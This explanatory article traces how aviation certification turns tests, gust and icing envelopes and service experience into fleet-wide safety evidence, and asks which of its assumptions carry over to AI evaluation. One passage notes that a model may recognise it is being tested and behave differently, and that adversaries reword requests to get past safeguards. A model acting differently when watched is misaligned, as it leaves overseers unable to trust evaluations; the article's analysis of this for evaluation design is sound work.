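# What aviation safety evidence assumes about physics, weather and attackers, and what of it still works for AI

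## How does a test on one aircraft become evidence about a fleet?

A type certificate is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer earns it once, with a handful of test aircraft and extensive calculations, and every aircraft of that design then relies on it. For example, engineers bend the wings of one airframe to the edge of failure, and do not repeat the test on each new airliner before delivery.

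AI developers also test a model before release, and many people then rely on the results. Whether aviation's way of reasoning from tests could work for AI depends on what that reasoning assumes. Those assumptions are easiest to see by following one aircraft test from start to finish.

### How a regulator approves a design

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. Its procedures are in *Part 21* of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the government's online text of federal rules. An applicant must show that the design complies with every applicable requirement and tell the FAA how it did so. The agreed method, called a means of compliance, can be analysis, a ground test, a flight test, or comparison with an approved design. If a design has a novel feature that existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions meant to secure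 an equivalent level of safety.

The certificate covers the drawings, materials and manufacturing processes that define the design, and the aircraft's operating limitations. It has no fixed expiry date and stays in force until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends it, revokes it or sets an end date.

eCFR's *Part 25* contains the requirements for large airliners. Those for systems such as hydraulics and electrical power are based on failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft or its occupants caused by one or more failures or errors. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on acceptable ways to comply, grades failure conditions by severity and sets the highest acceptable probability for each grade.

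| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable: one or more times in the life of each aircraft | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Remote: not in the life of each aircraft, but several times across a number of aircraft of the type | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
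| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote: a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable: not expected in the whole life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in a billion or less |

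The average in the last column covers the whole fleet. Analysts divide the number of times they predict the condition will occur over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. Suppose 1,000 aircraft fly 60,000 hours each, or 60 million hours in total. At one in a billion per hour, the expected number of occurrences is 0.06, which fits the wording "not expected in the whole life of all aircraft".

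The FAA treats the figure as an aid to engineering judgment, and a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that something is extremely improbable. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and designers must assume that single failures will happen, however low their calculated probability.

### One wing test from start to finish

Separate rules cover wing strength, and they use loads instead of probabilities. Limit load is the greatest load engineers expect in service. Ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a factor of safety, normally 1.5. Sections 25.301 to 25.305 of the eCFR require the structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation and ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing.

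Boeing ran static tests on the 787, in which engineers load an airframe on the ground, from September 2008 to March 2010. It took the structure to limit load first, and later to ultimate load, on 28 March 2010 in Everett, Washington. Boeing (2010) announced that day that it had loaded the test airframe to 150 percent of the most extreme forces it expected the aircraft to meet, and that the wings had flexed upward by about 25 feet (7.6 metres). The test lasted more than two hours and produced thousands of data points, according to AIN's *Boeing Completes Ultimate-Load Wing Test on 787* (2010). The engineers also pressurised the fuselage to 150 percent of its normal maximum.

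The wing held. Boeing described the first results as positive but said it needed more analysis. Ten days later, after that analysis, Boeing (2010) confirmed that the airframe had passed.

The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) explains that showing compliance by test alone is impractical in most cases. A wing meets many combinations of speed, weight and manoeuvre, and a test to ultimate load often leaves the structure permanently bent, so engineers can test only a few of them. They may combine several load cases in one test, each critical for a different part of the structure. For the rest they rely on calculation, usually with a finite element model, which divides the structure into many small pieces and computes the stress in each. The FAA considers such a model of a complex modern structure reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it.

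So the most valuable result of the test is the comparison between predicted and measured strains. If they disagree, the FAA expects an investigation even if nothing broke.

A wing that breaks early in a test does not necessarily rule out a design. An Airbus A380 test wing fractured at 145 percent of limit load, about 3 percent short of the target, according to AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?*. Airbus expected to refine the wing at certain points without redesigning it. Under the FAA guidance, the amount of further testing needed after such a break depends on how well the engineers understand it and whether the test can still validate their analysis.

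### From one airframe to every aircraft

The test on 28 March 2010 established only that one airframe held under the loads applied to it. The conclusion that every aircraft of the type will hold in service for decades is an inference from that result.

To apply test results from one aircraft to the others, somebody has to show that the aircraft are alike. The maker must inspect the test article and state that it conforms to the design, and nobody may change it between that check and the FAA's own test. The eCFR text also requires the design file to include whatever data the FAA needs to judge "later products of the same type" by comparison. If a maker proposes a change so extensive that it requires a substantially complete new investigation, it must apply for a new certificate.

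Even conforming parts vary a little, because no two batches of metal or composite are identical. Under eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, engineers must test enough samples to set strength values statistically. If one member carries the whole load, they must have 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of the material will meet the chosen value. If other members could take over the load, the required share of material falls to 90 percent.

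A maker that relies on tests alone still has to allow for variation in strength, since the one part it tested may have come from a strong batch. For metal parts with a single load path, the FAA accepts an extra factor of 1.15 on the test load, which raises the ultimate test from 1.5 to 1.725 times limit load.

How much a rig test shows about aircraft in service depends on how engineers set limit load, the highest load they expect the aircraft to meet. If they are right, a wing that survives 150 percent of that load has a 50 percent margin. If they set it too low, the real margin is smaller. Part 25 therefore requires them to check their methods for computing loads against measurements in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable. Other rules define envelopes for gusts and icing, which are the ranges of conditions in which a maker must show that the design is safe. Makers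 must also correct flight-test results to a standard atmosphere so that results from hot and cold days can be compared. The correction works because the effects of temperature and pressure on an aircraft follow known laws.

A static test shows little about how a structure ages, because metal that carries a load once may crack after carrying a smaller one 50,000 times. Makers therefore run a separate fatigue test, which repeats the loads of ordinary flying on a full-scale structure. Yiu, Bulmer and Webb, engineers writing about tests at the manufacturer GKN Aerospace, say that tests of metal structures must usually cover two "design service goals", or twice the working life that the maker plans for. Makers then test the structure for a further period with damage in it, and check how much strength remains.

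After approval, the fleet continues to provide evidence. A certificate holder must report listed failures to the FAA within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. If the FAA orders a correction and finds that the design has to change, the eCFR section on required design changes requires the holder to make the approved change available to operators of the aircraft already in service.

How much this later evidence matters is clear from a model that the computer scientist Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, set out to explain why certification has worked. Let p be the probability that a design has no dangerous fault, and let f be the chance that a faulty design fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

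p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as the fleet flies more. Careful analysis and review before approval make p high. The second term covers the case in which they missed a fault, and it shrinks as n grows. Rushby estimates that a successful aircraft type makes 100 million to a billion flights over its life, compared with perhaps 1,000 test flights before approval. Suppose a hidden fault causes a failure once in a million flights. A thousand test flights would miss it 99.9 percent of the time, but a hundred million flights in service would almost certainly expose it.

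Test flights therefore cannot support a forecast for the whole life of the type. Rushby argues that the regulator at first needs confidence only in the first months of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence about the next period and its larger fleet. He cites a result that, with p above 0.9, the forecast stays well above p as long as the failure-free flights so far exceed a tenth of the total the forecast covers. So 1,000 failure-free flights support a forecast out to nearly 10,000 flights, and 10,000 support one out to nearly 100,000. The scheme depends on honest reporting, quick repair and early failures not being catastrophic. This last condition is one reason the ban on single failures leading to catastrophe matters so much.

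### The three preconditions

Rushby observes that assurance needs both the system and its environment to be predictable. His formula needs this because it uses a single number, f, for every flight and treats the flights as independent. That is reasonable if the aircraft keeps behaving as it did, it meets the same mix of conditions, and nobody is choosing the flights on which a fault would do the most damage. The wing test depends on the same three preconditions.

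**Stable behaviour** means that the thing tested follows the same regularities in service as in the test. Much of this is written into the rules, which require conformity checks, statistics on materials, and maintenance. When the FAA asks for convincing evidence that a condition is extremely improbable, it means in an aircraft that is built, operated and maintained in the approved way. The strength rules also assume that aluminium and carbon fibre respond to a force in the same way whether it comes from a test rig or from the air. They leave this unstated because engineers have no reason to doubt it.

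In a **known environment**, the conditions met in service are bounded, or someone has measured how often they occur. This is the most explicit of the three preconditions. Limit load, for example, is the highest load expected in service. For systems, the FAA limits the severity of outside conditions that an applicant should consider to "those established by certification standards and precedence".

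**No adaptive attacker** means that nobody is studying the design or its defences and picking the conditions most likely to defeat it. The rules for proof of strength, sections 25.301 to 25.307, contain no load case for an attacker. The FAA's definition of an external event for system safety covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes but leaves out sabotage, which aviation handles by other means. Leaving attackers out is sensible for a wing because gusts don't target weak points. The A380 test wing broke between its inner and outer engine mountings, but that doesn't make gusts any more likely to strike there.

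### Why each precondition is in doubt for AI

A general-purpose AI model is a program that a developer trains on a very large body of text, and often images and other data. People can use it for many kinds of work, including some the developer didn't plan for. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. An evaluation is a test in which someone gives the model set tasks or situations and scores what it does. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop the model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully, such as training it to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks certain answers.

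A model's behaviour may not be stable, because it depends heavily on how people use the model. Better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or further training may draw out abilities that an evaluation missed, a process called elicitation. Training also shapes behaviour only through examples, and it is hard to predict generalisation, which is how the model behaves in situations outside those examples. Unlike a wing, a model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result.

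A model's environment includes anything users choose to type and, if the model works as an agent, web pages, files and other programs that its developer has never seen. It is hard to define a limit load for a conversation. Developers can count the requests they receive, but the mix may change whenever people find a new use for the model.

The last precondition is the hardest to defend, because some people want the help that a safeguard is meant to refuse. They can study how it responds, reword a request as often as their access allows, and share whatever works.

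## How do certification rules turn weather into numbers?

Regulators have to describe a known environment in numbers, because an engineer cannot calculate a load from "severe turbulence" or an ice thickness from "a bad winter cloud". For each hazard, they chose a few measurable quantities, such as gust speed or the amount of water in a cloud, and set the values that a design must withstand.

### A gust as a formula

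When an airliner flies into rising air, its wings suddenly produce more lift and bend upwards. *Gust and turbulence loads*, section 25.341 of the federal rules (eCFR), requires engineers to calculate the resulting loads for single gusts and, separately, for long stretches of turbulence.

A single gust has a fixed shape in these calculations. Its speed rises smoothly from zero to a peak and falls back to zero:

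U = (Uds / 2) × [1 − cos(πs / H)], for s between 0 and 2H

The peak speed depends on the altitude, the aircraft and the length of the gust:

Uds = Uref × Fg × (H / 350)^(1/6)

The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the speed of the gust at a given point, in feet per second, at right angles to the flight path.
- s is the distance that the aircraft has flown into the gust, in feet.
- H is the gradient distance, in feet, over which the gust builds up to its peak. The whole gust is 2H long.
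- Uds is the design gust velocity, which is the speed at the peak.
- Uref is the reference gust velocity, which the rule gives for each altitude.
- Fg is the flight profile alleviation factor. Uref assumes that the aircraft spends all its time at one altitude, and Fg corrects for the time it is likely to spend there. The factor rises in a straight line from its lowest value at sea level to 1 at the aircraft's maximum operating altitude.

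For speeds up to the design cruising speed, Uref is 56 feet per second (17 metres per second) at sea level, 44 at 15,000 feet and 20.86 at 60,000 feet, with straight lines in between. For the design dive speed, which is higher, the rule halves these values. All of them are equivalent airspeeds, meaning speeds scaled to air of sea-level density, because thin air pushes less hard at the same true speed. The 60,000-foot figure has two decimal places because it lies on an older line. The FAA's *Revised Discrete Gust Load Design Requirements* (1994), the proposal that led to the present rule, stopped at 26 feet per second at 50,000 feet, and extending its line to 60,000 feet gives 20.86.

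Suppose an airliner has an Fg of 0.8 at sea level. The longest gust the rule requires has an H of 350 feet and a peak of 44.8 feet per second. The shortest has an H of 30 feet and a peak of about 30 feet per second. At 500 feet per second, or roughly 300 knots, the aircraft crosses the long gust in 1.4 seconds and the short one in about an eighth of a second.

The weaker, shorter gust may still cause the higher load in some part of the aircraft if its timing matches that part's natural rate of vibration. Engineers must therefore try enough values of H to find the worst one for each load. According to the FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014), 10 to 20 values have been enough in the past. The older rule used a single length, 12.5 times the wing's average front-to-back width, and engineers generally treated the aircraft as rigid when calculating its motion. That assumption became less realistic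 as airliners grew larger, faster and more flexible.

The gust speeds come from measurements in flight. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), NASA's predecessor, began measuring gusts in 1933. From 1946, recorders on airliners in ordinary service logged speed, height and load factor, which is the lift on an aircraft as a multiple of its weight. Engineers could use these records to calculate the gust that had caused each jolt. This programme ended for airliners in 1971. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority later used digital flight recorders, which took readings often enough to detect gusts of many lengths. The FAA used the British data to support the gust speeds and lengths in its 1994 proposal.

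The reference speeds represent gusts that occur once in 70,000 flight hours, according to the FAA's guidance on gust loads. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft flying 60,000 hours each, the fleet would meet about 860 such gusts, and more than half of the aircraft would meet at least one. Only some of these encounters would produce limit load, because the aircraft would also have to be at the critical speed and weight.

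In 1980 the FAA introduced criteria for continuous turbulence, based on studies by Boeing and Lockheed. It also kept the older requirement for single gusts, because it recognised that some gusts might lie outside the normal statistical distribution.

### Limit load and the factor of 1.5

To find limit load, engineers add the load from the worst gust to the load the part already carries in steady, level flight. They multiply the sum by 1.5 to get ultimate load.

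The safety factor of 1.5 applies to the steady load and the gust load combined, so the margin against a stronger gust can be greater than 50 percent. If steady flight puts 100 units of load on part of a wing and the worst design gust adds another 100, limit load is 200 and ultimate load is 300. If the gust load grows in proportion to gust speed, a gust would have to be twice as fast as the design gust to bring the total to 300.

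Nobody derived the 1.5 factor of safety from gust statistics. In *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, Zipay, Modlin and Larsen find no single origin for it. The usual factor in the early 1920s was about 2. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were already flying safely by then.

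The factor mainly covers loads above limit load and the extra bending they cause. It also allows for parts that are slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. Zipay and colleagues stress that it does not cover analysis mistakes, poor design, variation in material strength or manufacturing errors. Those have their own controls, such as the statistical tests of materials described earlier. If the factor also had to cover weak metal, it would leave less margin for strong gusts.

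Airliners sometimes exceed limit load, and a few have broken up. In 1966 violent turbulence over Gotemba, Japan, subjected a Boeing 707 to a load well above the design limit. In 1981 a tornado destroyed a Fokker F28 near Rotterdam and killed all 17 people on board. Other aircraft have survived, including a DC-8 that met a thunderstorm in 1963, lost an engine in a dive and landed.

In a review for the US Air Force, Muller and Schmid noted that engineers seeking more efficient airframes tended to challenge safety factors. They expected that some factor would still be necessary because it covers so many contingencies. The reference gusts are based on measured frequencies, but the evidence for the 1.5 factor is decades of safe flying with it.

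### An envelope for icing

Water droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below 0 °C and freeze when an aircraft hits them. The amount of water determines how fast ice can build up. Droplet size affects where the ice forms, because small droplets tend to follow the air around a wing while larger ones keep going straight and hit it. Temperature affects whether the water freezes at once or runs back along the surface first.

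Appendix C of Part 25 combines these three quantities in an envelope that engineers have used since 1964. Jeck (2002), in *Icing Design Envelopes (14 CFR Parts 25 and 29, Appendix C)*, describes the envelope's two sets of curves. "Continuous maximum" icing represents conditions in layer clouds, averaged over 17.4 nautical miles (32 kilometres), and engineers traditionally apply it to the airframe. "Intermittent maximum" icing represents conditions in tall, heaped clouds, averaged over 2.6 nautical miles (4.8 kilometres), and engineers traditionally apply it to the engines.

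For a given temperature and drop size, a curve shows the "probable maximum" amount of liquid water. Researchers intended this to be the 99th percentile, the amount that only 1 percent of cases exceed. Drop size here means the median volume diameter, the diameter at which half of the water is in smaller drops and half is in larger ones.

For example, in a layer cloud at −10 °C with drops of 15 micrometres, the design value is 0.6 grams of liquid water per cubic metre of air. Few clouds stay that wet over long distances, so engineers may use a lower average for them. For 100 nautical miles, they multiply 0.6 by 0.46, which gives 0.28 grams. For an aircraft that circles for 45 minutes while waiting to land, they use the full 0.6, assuming the aircraft never leaves the wettest part of the cloud.

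The first data came from flights by the US Weather Bureau and NACA in the winters of 1946 to 1950. Jeck's *28 000 NMI of Microphysical Measurements in Supercooled Clouds* reports that these flights yielded about 4,700 nautical miles of useful measurements, mainly over the north-central and north-western United States. The researchers collected ice on rotating cylinders of several diameters. Thin cylinders catch small drops more readily than thick ones do, so the researchers could calculate the amount of water and the typical drop size by comparing the ice on each cylinder.

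In 1949, Jones and Lewis' *Recommended Values of Meteorological Factors* proposed design values based on the available observations and used theory to fill the gaps. A 1952 NACA study estimated a probability of 0.001 that conditions in any single icing encounter would exceed those values, according to Icinganalysis' *NACA-TN-2738* (2023), part of a website that reviews historical icing research. That probability is for water content, drop size and temperature taken together, whereas the 99th percentile in Appendix C is for water content at a given drop size and temperature.

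Later measurements support the early ones. Jeck combined the NACA data with data from flights in the 1970s and 1980s that used electronic and optical instruments. The combined data cover 28,000 nautical miles. The old and new measurements agreed well on water content and drop size, although the methods were completely different.

The envelope is still an incomplete description of nature. It leaves out drops smaller than 15 micrometres because engineers in the early 1950s considered them unimportant for large, thick wings. It also assumes that clouds with large drops can extend for 300 nautical miles or more, although such clouds are rare and short in the measurements. Designers use the envelope to determine what the aircraft must survive, so it can be harsher than the weather.

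Test conditions can be harsher too. In Jeck's example, a wind tunnel holds the water content at 0.5 grams per cubic metre while air flows at 150 knots. After 24 minutes, equivalent to 60 nautical miles of flight, the exposure is more severe than 99 percent of natural encounters in layer clouds between 0 and −10 °C. A test pilot looking for real ice would usually find much less water, because half of such encounters average below about 0.15 to 0.2 grams per cubic metre.

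Crews on the early flights usually looked for heavy icing and often flew through the same cloud several times. Their flights were good evidence of how severe icing could be, but a NACA report quoted in Icinganalysis' *Meteorology publications by Porter Perkins* warned that nobody could tell from them how often an airliner on a routine schedule would meet those conditions. That frequency matters for calculating risk, and in the early 1950s NACA began to measure it by fitting icing meters to airliners and weather reconnaissance aircraft.

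### What the accepted probabilities mean

Engineers designing a wing need to know how strong a gust it must withstand. For a system that protects the aircraft from gusts or ice, they also need to know how often the hazard occurs, so they can combine that frequency with the probability that the system has failed. The FAA's guidance on system safety lists probabilities that an applicant may use without further justification. These are the main entries for weather.

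| Condition | Accepted probability |
|---|---|
| Icing within Appendix C | 1 |
| Large-drop icing within Appendix O | 10⁻² per flight hour |
| Icing beyond the conditions for which the aircraft has approval | No accepted standard data |
| A specific icing condition, such as the largest drops, on a given flight | No accepted standard data |
| Limit design gust and turbulence | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour |
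| Tail wind above 10 knots at take-off or landing | 10⁻² or 3 × 10⁻³ per flight, depending on the source |
| Air temperature below −70 °C | No accepted standard data |

Giving Appendix C icing a probability of 1 means that an applicant cannot count good weather as protection, even though not every flight meets ice. If losing a system would be catastrophic in icing but harmless otherwise, the system's own failures must be extremely improbable, at about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, as if the aircraft were always in icing.

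Appendix O, which the FAA added after a fatal accident at Roselawn, Indiana, covers larger drops than Appendix C. If losing the system mattered only in Appendix O conditions, the applicant could use 10⁻² per hour as the probability of meeting them. The probability that the system had already failed when the aircraft met large drops would then have to be about 10⁻⁷ or less.

The figure for a limit gust, once in 70,000 hours, is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is close to the gust rule's 10⁻⁵.

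"No accepted standard data" appears where nobody has agreed on a frequency. An applicant that wants to use a probability below 1 must then justify it with "statistically valid data or supporting service experience", and the FAA advises applicants to get its agreement early. Without such evidence, the applicant must assume that the condition is present. For example, an engineer who believes that icing beyond the approved conditions is rare, but has no data to show it, must still use a probability of 1.

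### A worked example with a gust

Some aircraft have a load-alleviation system, which moves control surfaces to reduce the load on the wing in a gust. Imagine one with two channels, either of which can do the job alone. To keep the example simple, assume that the aircraft needs the system only in a limit gust and that losing both channels in such a gust would be catastrophic. (A real system would also have to meet section 25.302, a separate rule on how systems and structures interact.)

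The catastrophe requires a limit gust to arrive when both channels are already lost:

rate of catastrophe = rate of limit gusts × probability that both channels are lost when the gust arrives

The target is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and the accepted rate of limit gusts is 10⁻⁵, so the probability that both channels are lost must be about 10⁻⁴ or less (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹). If the channels fail independently and are equally reliable, each may be out of action up to 1 percent of the time, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴.

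A single channel with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would pass the same calculation, but the FAA would not normally accept it. The guidance generally rules out designs in which one failure combined with bad weather leads to catastrophe. There is an exception for weather whose probability is "extremely remote", but a limit gust is about 100 times too common to qualify.

The second channel may fail without anyone noticing. The guidance normally limits the probability of such a hidden failure to 1 in 1,000, which is stricter than the 1 in 100 from the multiplication. For example, a channel that fails on average once in 100,000 hours would meet that limit if mechanics checked it every 100 hours.

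The multiplication also assumes that gusts and failures are independent. Strictly, the second term is the probability that both channels are lost given that a limit gust has arrived. This equals the ordinary probability of losing both only if the gust makes that loss neither more nor less likely. The FAA warns applicants that when they combine the probability of a weather condition with that of a system failure, they must make sure the two are independent or account properly for any connection between them.

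A thunderstorm could easily violate the assumption, because it can bring lightning as well as gusts. Suppose lightning disables both channels in one of every 1,000 limit gusts. That alone would cause catastrophes at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times the target, even if the channels almost never fail in calm air.

The two channels may also share a weakness unrelated to the weather, such as a power supply, a sensor or a design error. Analysts have to look for these common causes before they multiply the channels' failure probabilities. If they cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA expects them to add margin to the analysis or the design, or to show that the conclusion would hold anyway.

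### Why old measurements still apply

Gust records from 1950s airliners are useful for aircraft designed later. Modern wings bend differently in a gust, and the FAA changed its calculations to account for this. But both generations of aircraft fly through the same air, so engineers could keep the records and recalculate only how the aircraft responds.

Aircraft's exposure to the weather can change. A new type may fly higher or on different routes, and pilots can slow down or steer around storms. In 1994, the FAA left out a separate gust condition at one of the design speeds, relying partly on crews to keep to their existing practices in severe turbulence.

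Gust statistics do not change in response to a wing, even after engineers have worked out which gust length loads that wing most heavily.

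## What happens when the real environment differs from the one in the rules?

Regulators have to keep their description of even a known environment up to date. They may set too narrow a range of conditions at the start, or other people may change the conditions within that range. A manufacturer may install equipment that copes badly with a hazard that was always there. The atmosphere may also change slowly. Aviation has had to deal with each of these problems since 1994.

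Two US agencies handle most of the corrections when the real environment differs from the one in the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order them. The FAA can order changes, usually by issuing an airworthiness directive. This is a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in every US-registered aircraft that the directive covers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues directives for European designs.

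### Ice from larger drops

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, an ATR 72 twin-engined turboprop, was circling in icing conditions before its approach to Chicago. The FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* recounts that the aircraft was descending to 8,000 feet on autopilot when it suddenly rolled without any command from the pilots. It dived into a field near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board.

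The ATR 72 has deice boots, rubber strips along the front of the wing that inflate to break off ice. The NTSB (1996) concluded that a ridge of ice had formed behind the boots, where they could not remove it. When the wing met the air at a steep enough angle, the ridge made the airflow separate from the surface. This changed the pressure on an aileron, one of the hinged panels that roll the aircraft, and the aileron moved by itself.

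Large drops can cause this kind of ridge because they strike farther back on the wing. The layer-cloud curves in Appendix C stop at a median drop diameter of 40 micrometres. eCFR's *Appendix O to Part 25* now defines freezing drizzle as conditions in which the largest drops measure 100 to 500 micrometres. A manufacturer could therefore meet every requirement based on Appendix C without showing that its aircraft was safe in freezing drizzle.

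The NTSB found that incidents before the accident had shown how ice behind the boots could affect the ailerons. It blamed the crash on a series of failures by the manufacturer and by the French and American authorities. ATR objected strongly, and in its *Petition for Reconsideration* (1999) asked the NTSB to change its conclusions.

The FAA restricted the aircraft before the argument about blame was settled. An early directive banned ATRs from certain icing conditions unless operators modified the aircraft or adopted other procedures and training. It also limited the use of the autopilot. The FAA replaced that directive with *Airworthiness Directives; Aerospatiale Model ATR-42 and ATR-72 Series Airplanes* (1996), two months before the NTSB announced its findings.

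Changing the envelope took much longer. The NTSB had asked the FAA to extend it to freezing drizzle, freezing rain and mixtures of water and ice crystals, according to AOPA's *WX Watch*. The FAA proposed a rule in June 2010. On 4 November 2014 it published the final version, *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014), which created Appendix O.

A manufacturer can now choose to show that a new aircraft is safe in all Appendix O conditions, that it is safe in some of them, or only that the crew can detect the conditions and leave safely. AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Icing Certification Rule* reports that the large-drop requirement covers aircraft under 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) and that the FAA put the cost of compliance at $61.3 million.

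The rule applies to new designs, while older aircraft still depend on modifications and on crews who recognise dangerous ice and leave it in time. These protections can fail, as they did in 2010 when an ATR 72 crashed in Cuba, killing all 68 people on board. Cuban investigators blamed severe icing combined with crew errors.

### Phone signals beside the altimeter band

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by sending a signal to the ground and detecting the faint echo. Pilots rely on it to land in fog, and automatic landing and terrain warning systems also use its readings. In 2009 a faulty altimeter caused the automation on a Turkish Airlines flight to cut engine power too early on the approach to Amsterdam. The aircraft crashed and nine people died.

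Strong radio signals can also make altimeters give wrong readings, though mobile phones had nothing to do with that fault. Altimeters use frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. Until 2020, satellite services and other sources of weak signals used the nearby frequencies, so makers had little reason to build altimeters that could reject strong signals. In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates US radio frequencies, opened the range from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to mobile networks, including 5G. Even with a gap of 220 megahertz between the two ranges, phone companies could obey every rule and still interfere with altimeters.

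In October 2020 RTCA, a US body that drafts aviation standards, warned of a "major risk" that 5G signals would cause harmful interference to altimeters on all types of civil aircraft. The FAA issued its first directive on the subject, *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2021), in December 2021, about a month before it expected the 5G networks to start. The directive covered 6,834 US aircraft and banned low-visibility landings that depended on the altimeter wherever official notices warned of 5G signals.

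The FAA acted because it had seen no evidence that altimeters could withstand the 5G signals the FCC allowed, although nobody had traced an accident to 5G. The FAA treats weather the same way when an applicant has no data on how often a condition occurs.

The FAA then used measurements to relax some of its assumptions. Makers and airlines sent in data on how well particular altimeters resisted interference, and AT&T and Verizon supplied the locations and power of their transmitters. The FAA had first protected a circle of two nautical miles around each end of a runway, but it cut this to a rectangle and then to a trapezoid. The two companies also reduced power near some airports.

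Reports from aircraft in service were harder to interpret. By January 2023 the FAA had received more than 420 reports of altimeter anomalies near 5G transmitters. It decided that about 315 were unrelated to 5G, but it could not rule out 5G interference in roughly 100 others. Those unresolved cases included false warnings about terrain and nearby aircraft. The FAA feared that crews who heard many false warnings would react more slowly to a real one.

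These reports cannot show how much interference 5G caused. The FAA had collected no comparable reports before the networks started, and it could not prove that 5G caused any single event. It also closed some reports because they had too little information. The stronger evidence for a hazard came from tests of the altimeters and calculations of the signal.

In May 2023 the FAA replaced its first directive with a stricter one. From July, aircraft without resistant altimeters could not make the restricted landings anywhere in the 48 contiguous states. From February 2024, airlines could not fly those aircraft there at all. Airlines finished the upgrades by September 2023, according to Airways. The FAA has no power over phone transmitters, so the fix also relied on phone companies, which voluntarily agreed to limit their signals until 2028.

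The environment kept changing. Canada relaxed its limits on 5G on 1 July 2026, and on the same day a new FAA directive took effect for about 1,000 US aircraft that might fly there. A US law of July 2025 also ordered the FCC to auction frequencies even closer to those altimeters use, and no altimeter now in service can withstand the new signals.

In July 2026 the FAA adopted *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), which in effect sets an envelope of radio interference that altimeters must tolerate. Its engineers assumed that the strongest transmitter the FCC will allow is 35 feet (11 metres) from the aircraft. At that distance the signal carries about 1.1 watts per square metre for each megahertz, counting one of its two polarisations. They multiplied this by about four as a safety margin, which gives 4.4 watts. At the upper edge of the new phone band, altimeters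 must tolerate 8.9 watts, about double that.

Altimeters have less room for interference inside their own band. Stray signals there are far weaker, but a filter cannot remove them without also removing the echo. The FAA applied the same margin in this band and added an allowance for several transmitters acting together. The total equals the limit that altimeters must meet, which leaves no room for more interference.

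Most airliners must comply by 30 December 2030, one day before the new phone services may begin. Other aircraft have until 31 October 2034. The FAA expects the work to cost between $4.8 billion and $7.1 billion, and the winners of the FCC auction will pay most of it. The European group EUROCAE and RTCA are still drafting the detailed industry standard for the new altimeters, and EUROCAE's *WG-119* page gives a target date of 31 March 2027. EASA suggested that the FAA wait until engineers had validated the standard, but the FAA refused because a delay would have made the 2030 deadline harder to meet.

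### Old radiation and new software

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The air was smooth and clear. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB text on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site for US accident records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

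AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported that mechanics found a fault in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons, replaced the computer, and returned the aircraft to service. When Airbus examined the design, it found a possible weakness in a recent version of the software, L104, that could affect the many other aircraft using it.

On 28 November Airbus told operators that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed, in a statement quoted by AirInsight. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but could first make up to three flights without passengers to get an aircraft to a place where mechanics could do the work. The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft. Within days fewer than 100 still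 needed the change, according to an Airbus count reported in FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

The authorities acted so quickly because another uncommanded elevator movement could, EASA warned, overload the aircraft's structure in the worst case.

Radiation has always reached aircraft at cruising height. A single fast particle can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a computer's memory. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains how software can make such an event more or less dangerous. Several computers can do the same calculation and reject a result that disagrees with the majority. Software can also keep three copies of important data and repair a corrupted copy from the other two. Daniels, an engineer who used this method on the A380's landing gear, suspects that L104 added a function without such protection, though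 he stresses that this is a guess.

Officials have not yet established a cause. Investigators examined the computers at the French manufacturer, Thales, and the NTSB's inquiry remains open. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The radiation explanation therefore rests mainly on Airbus's own analysis.

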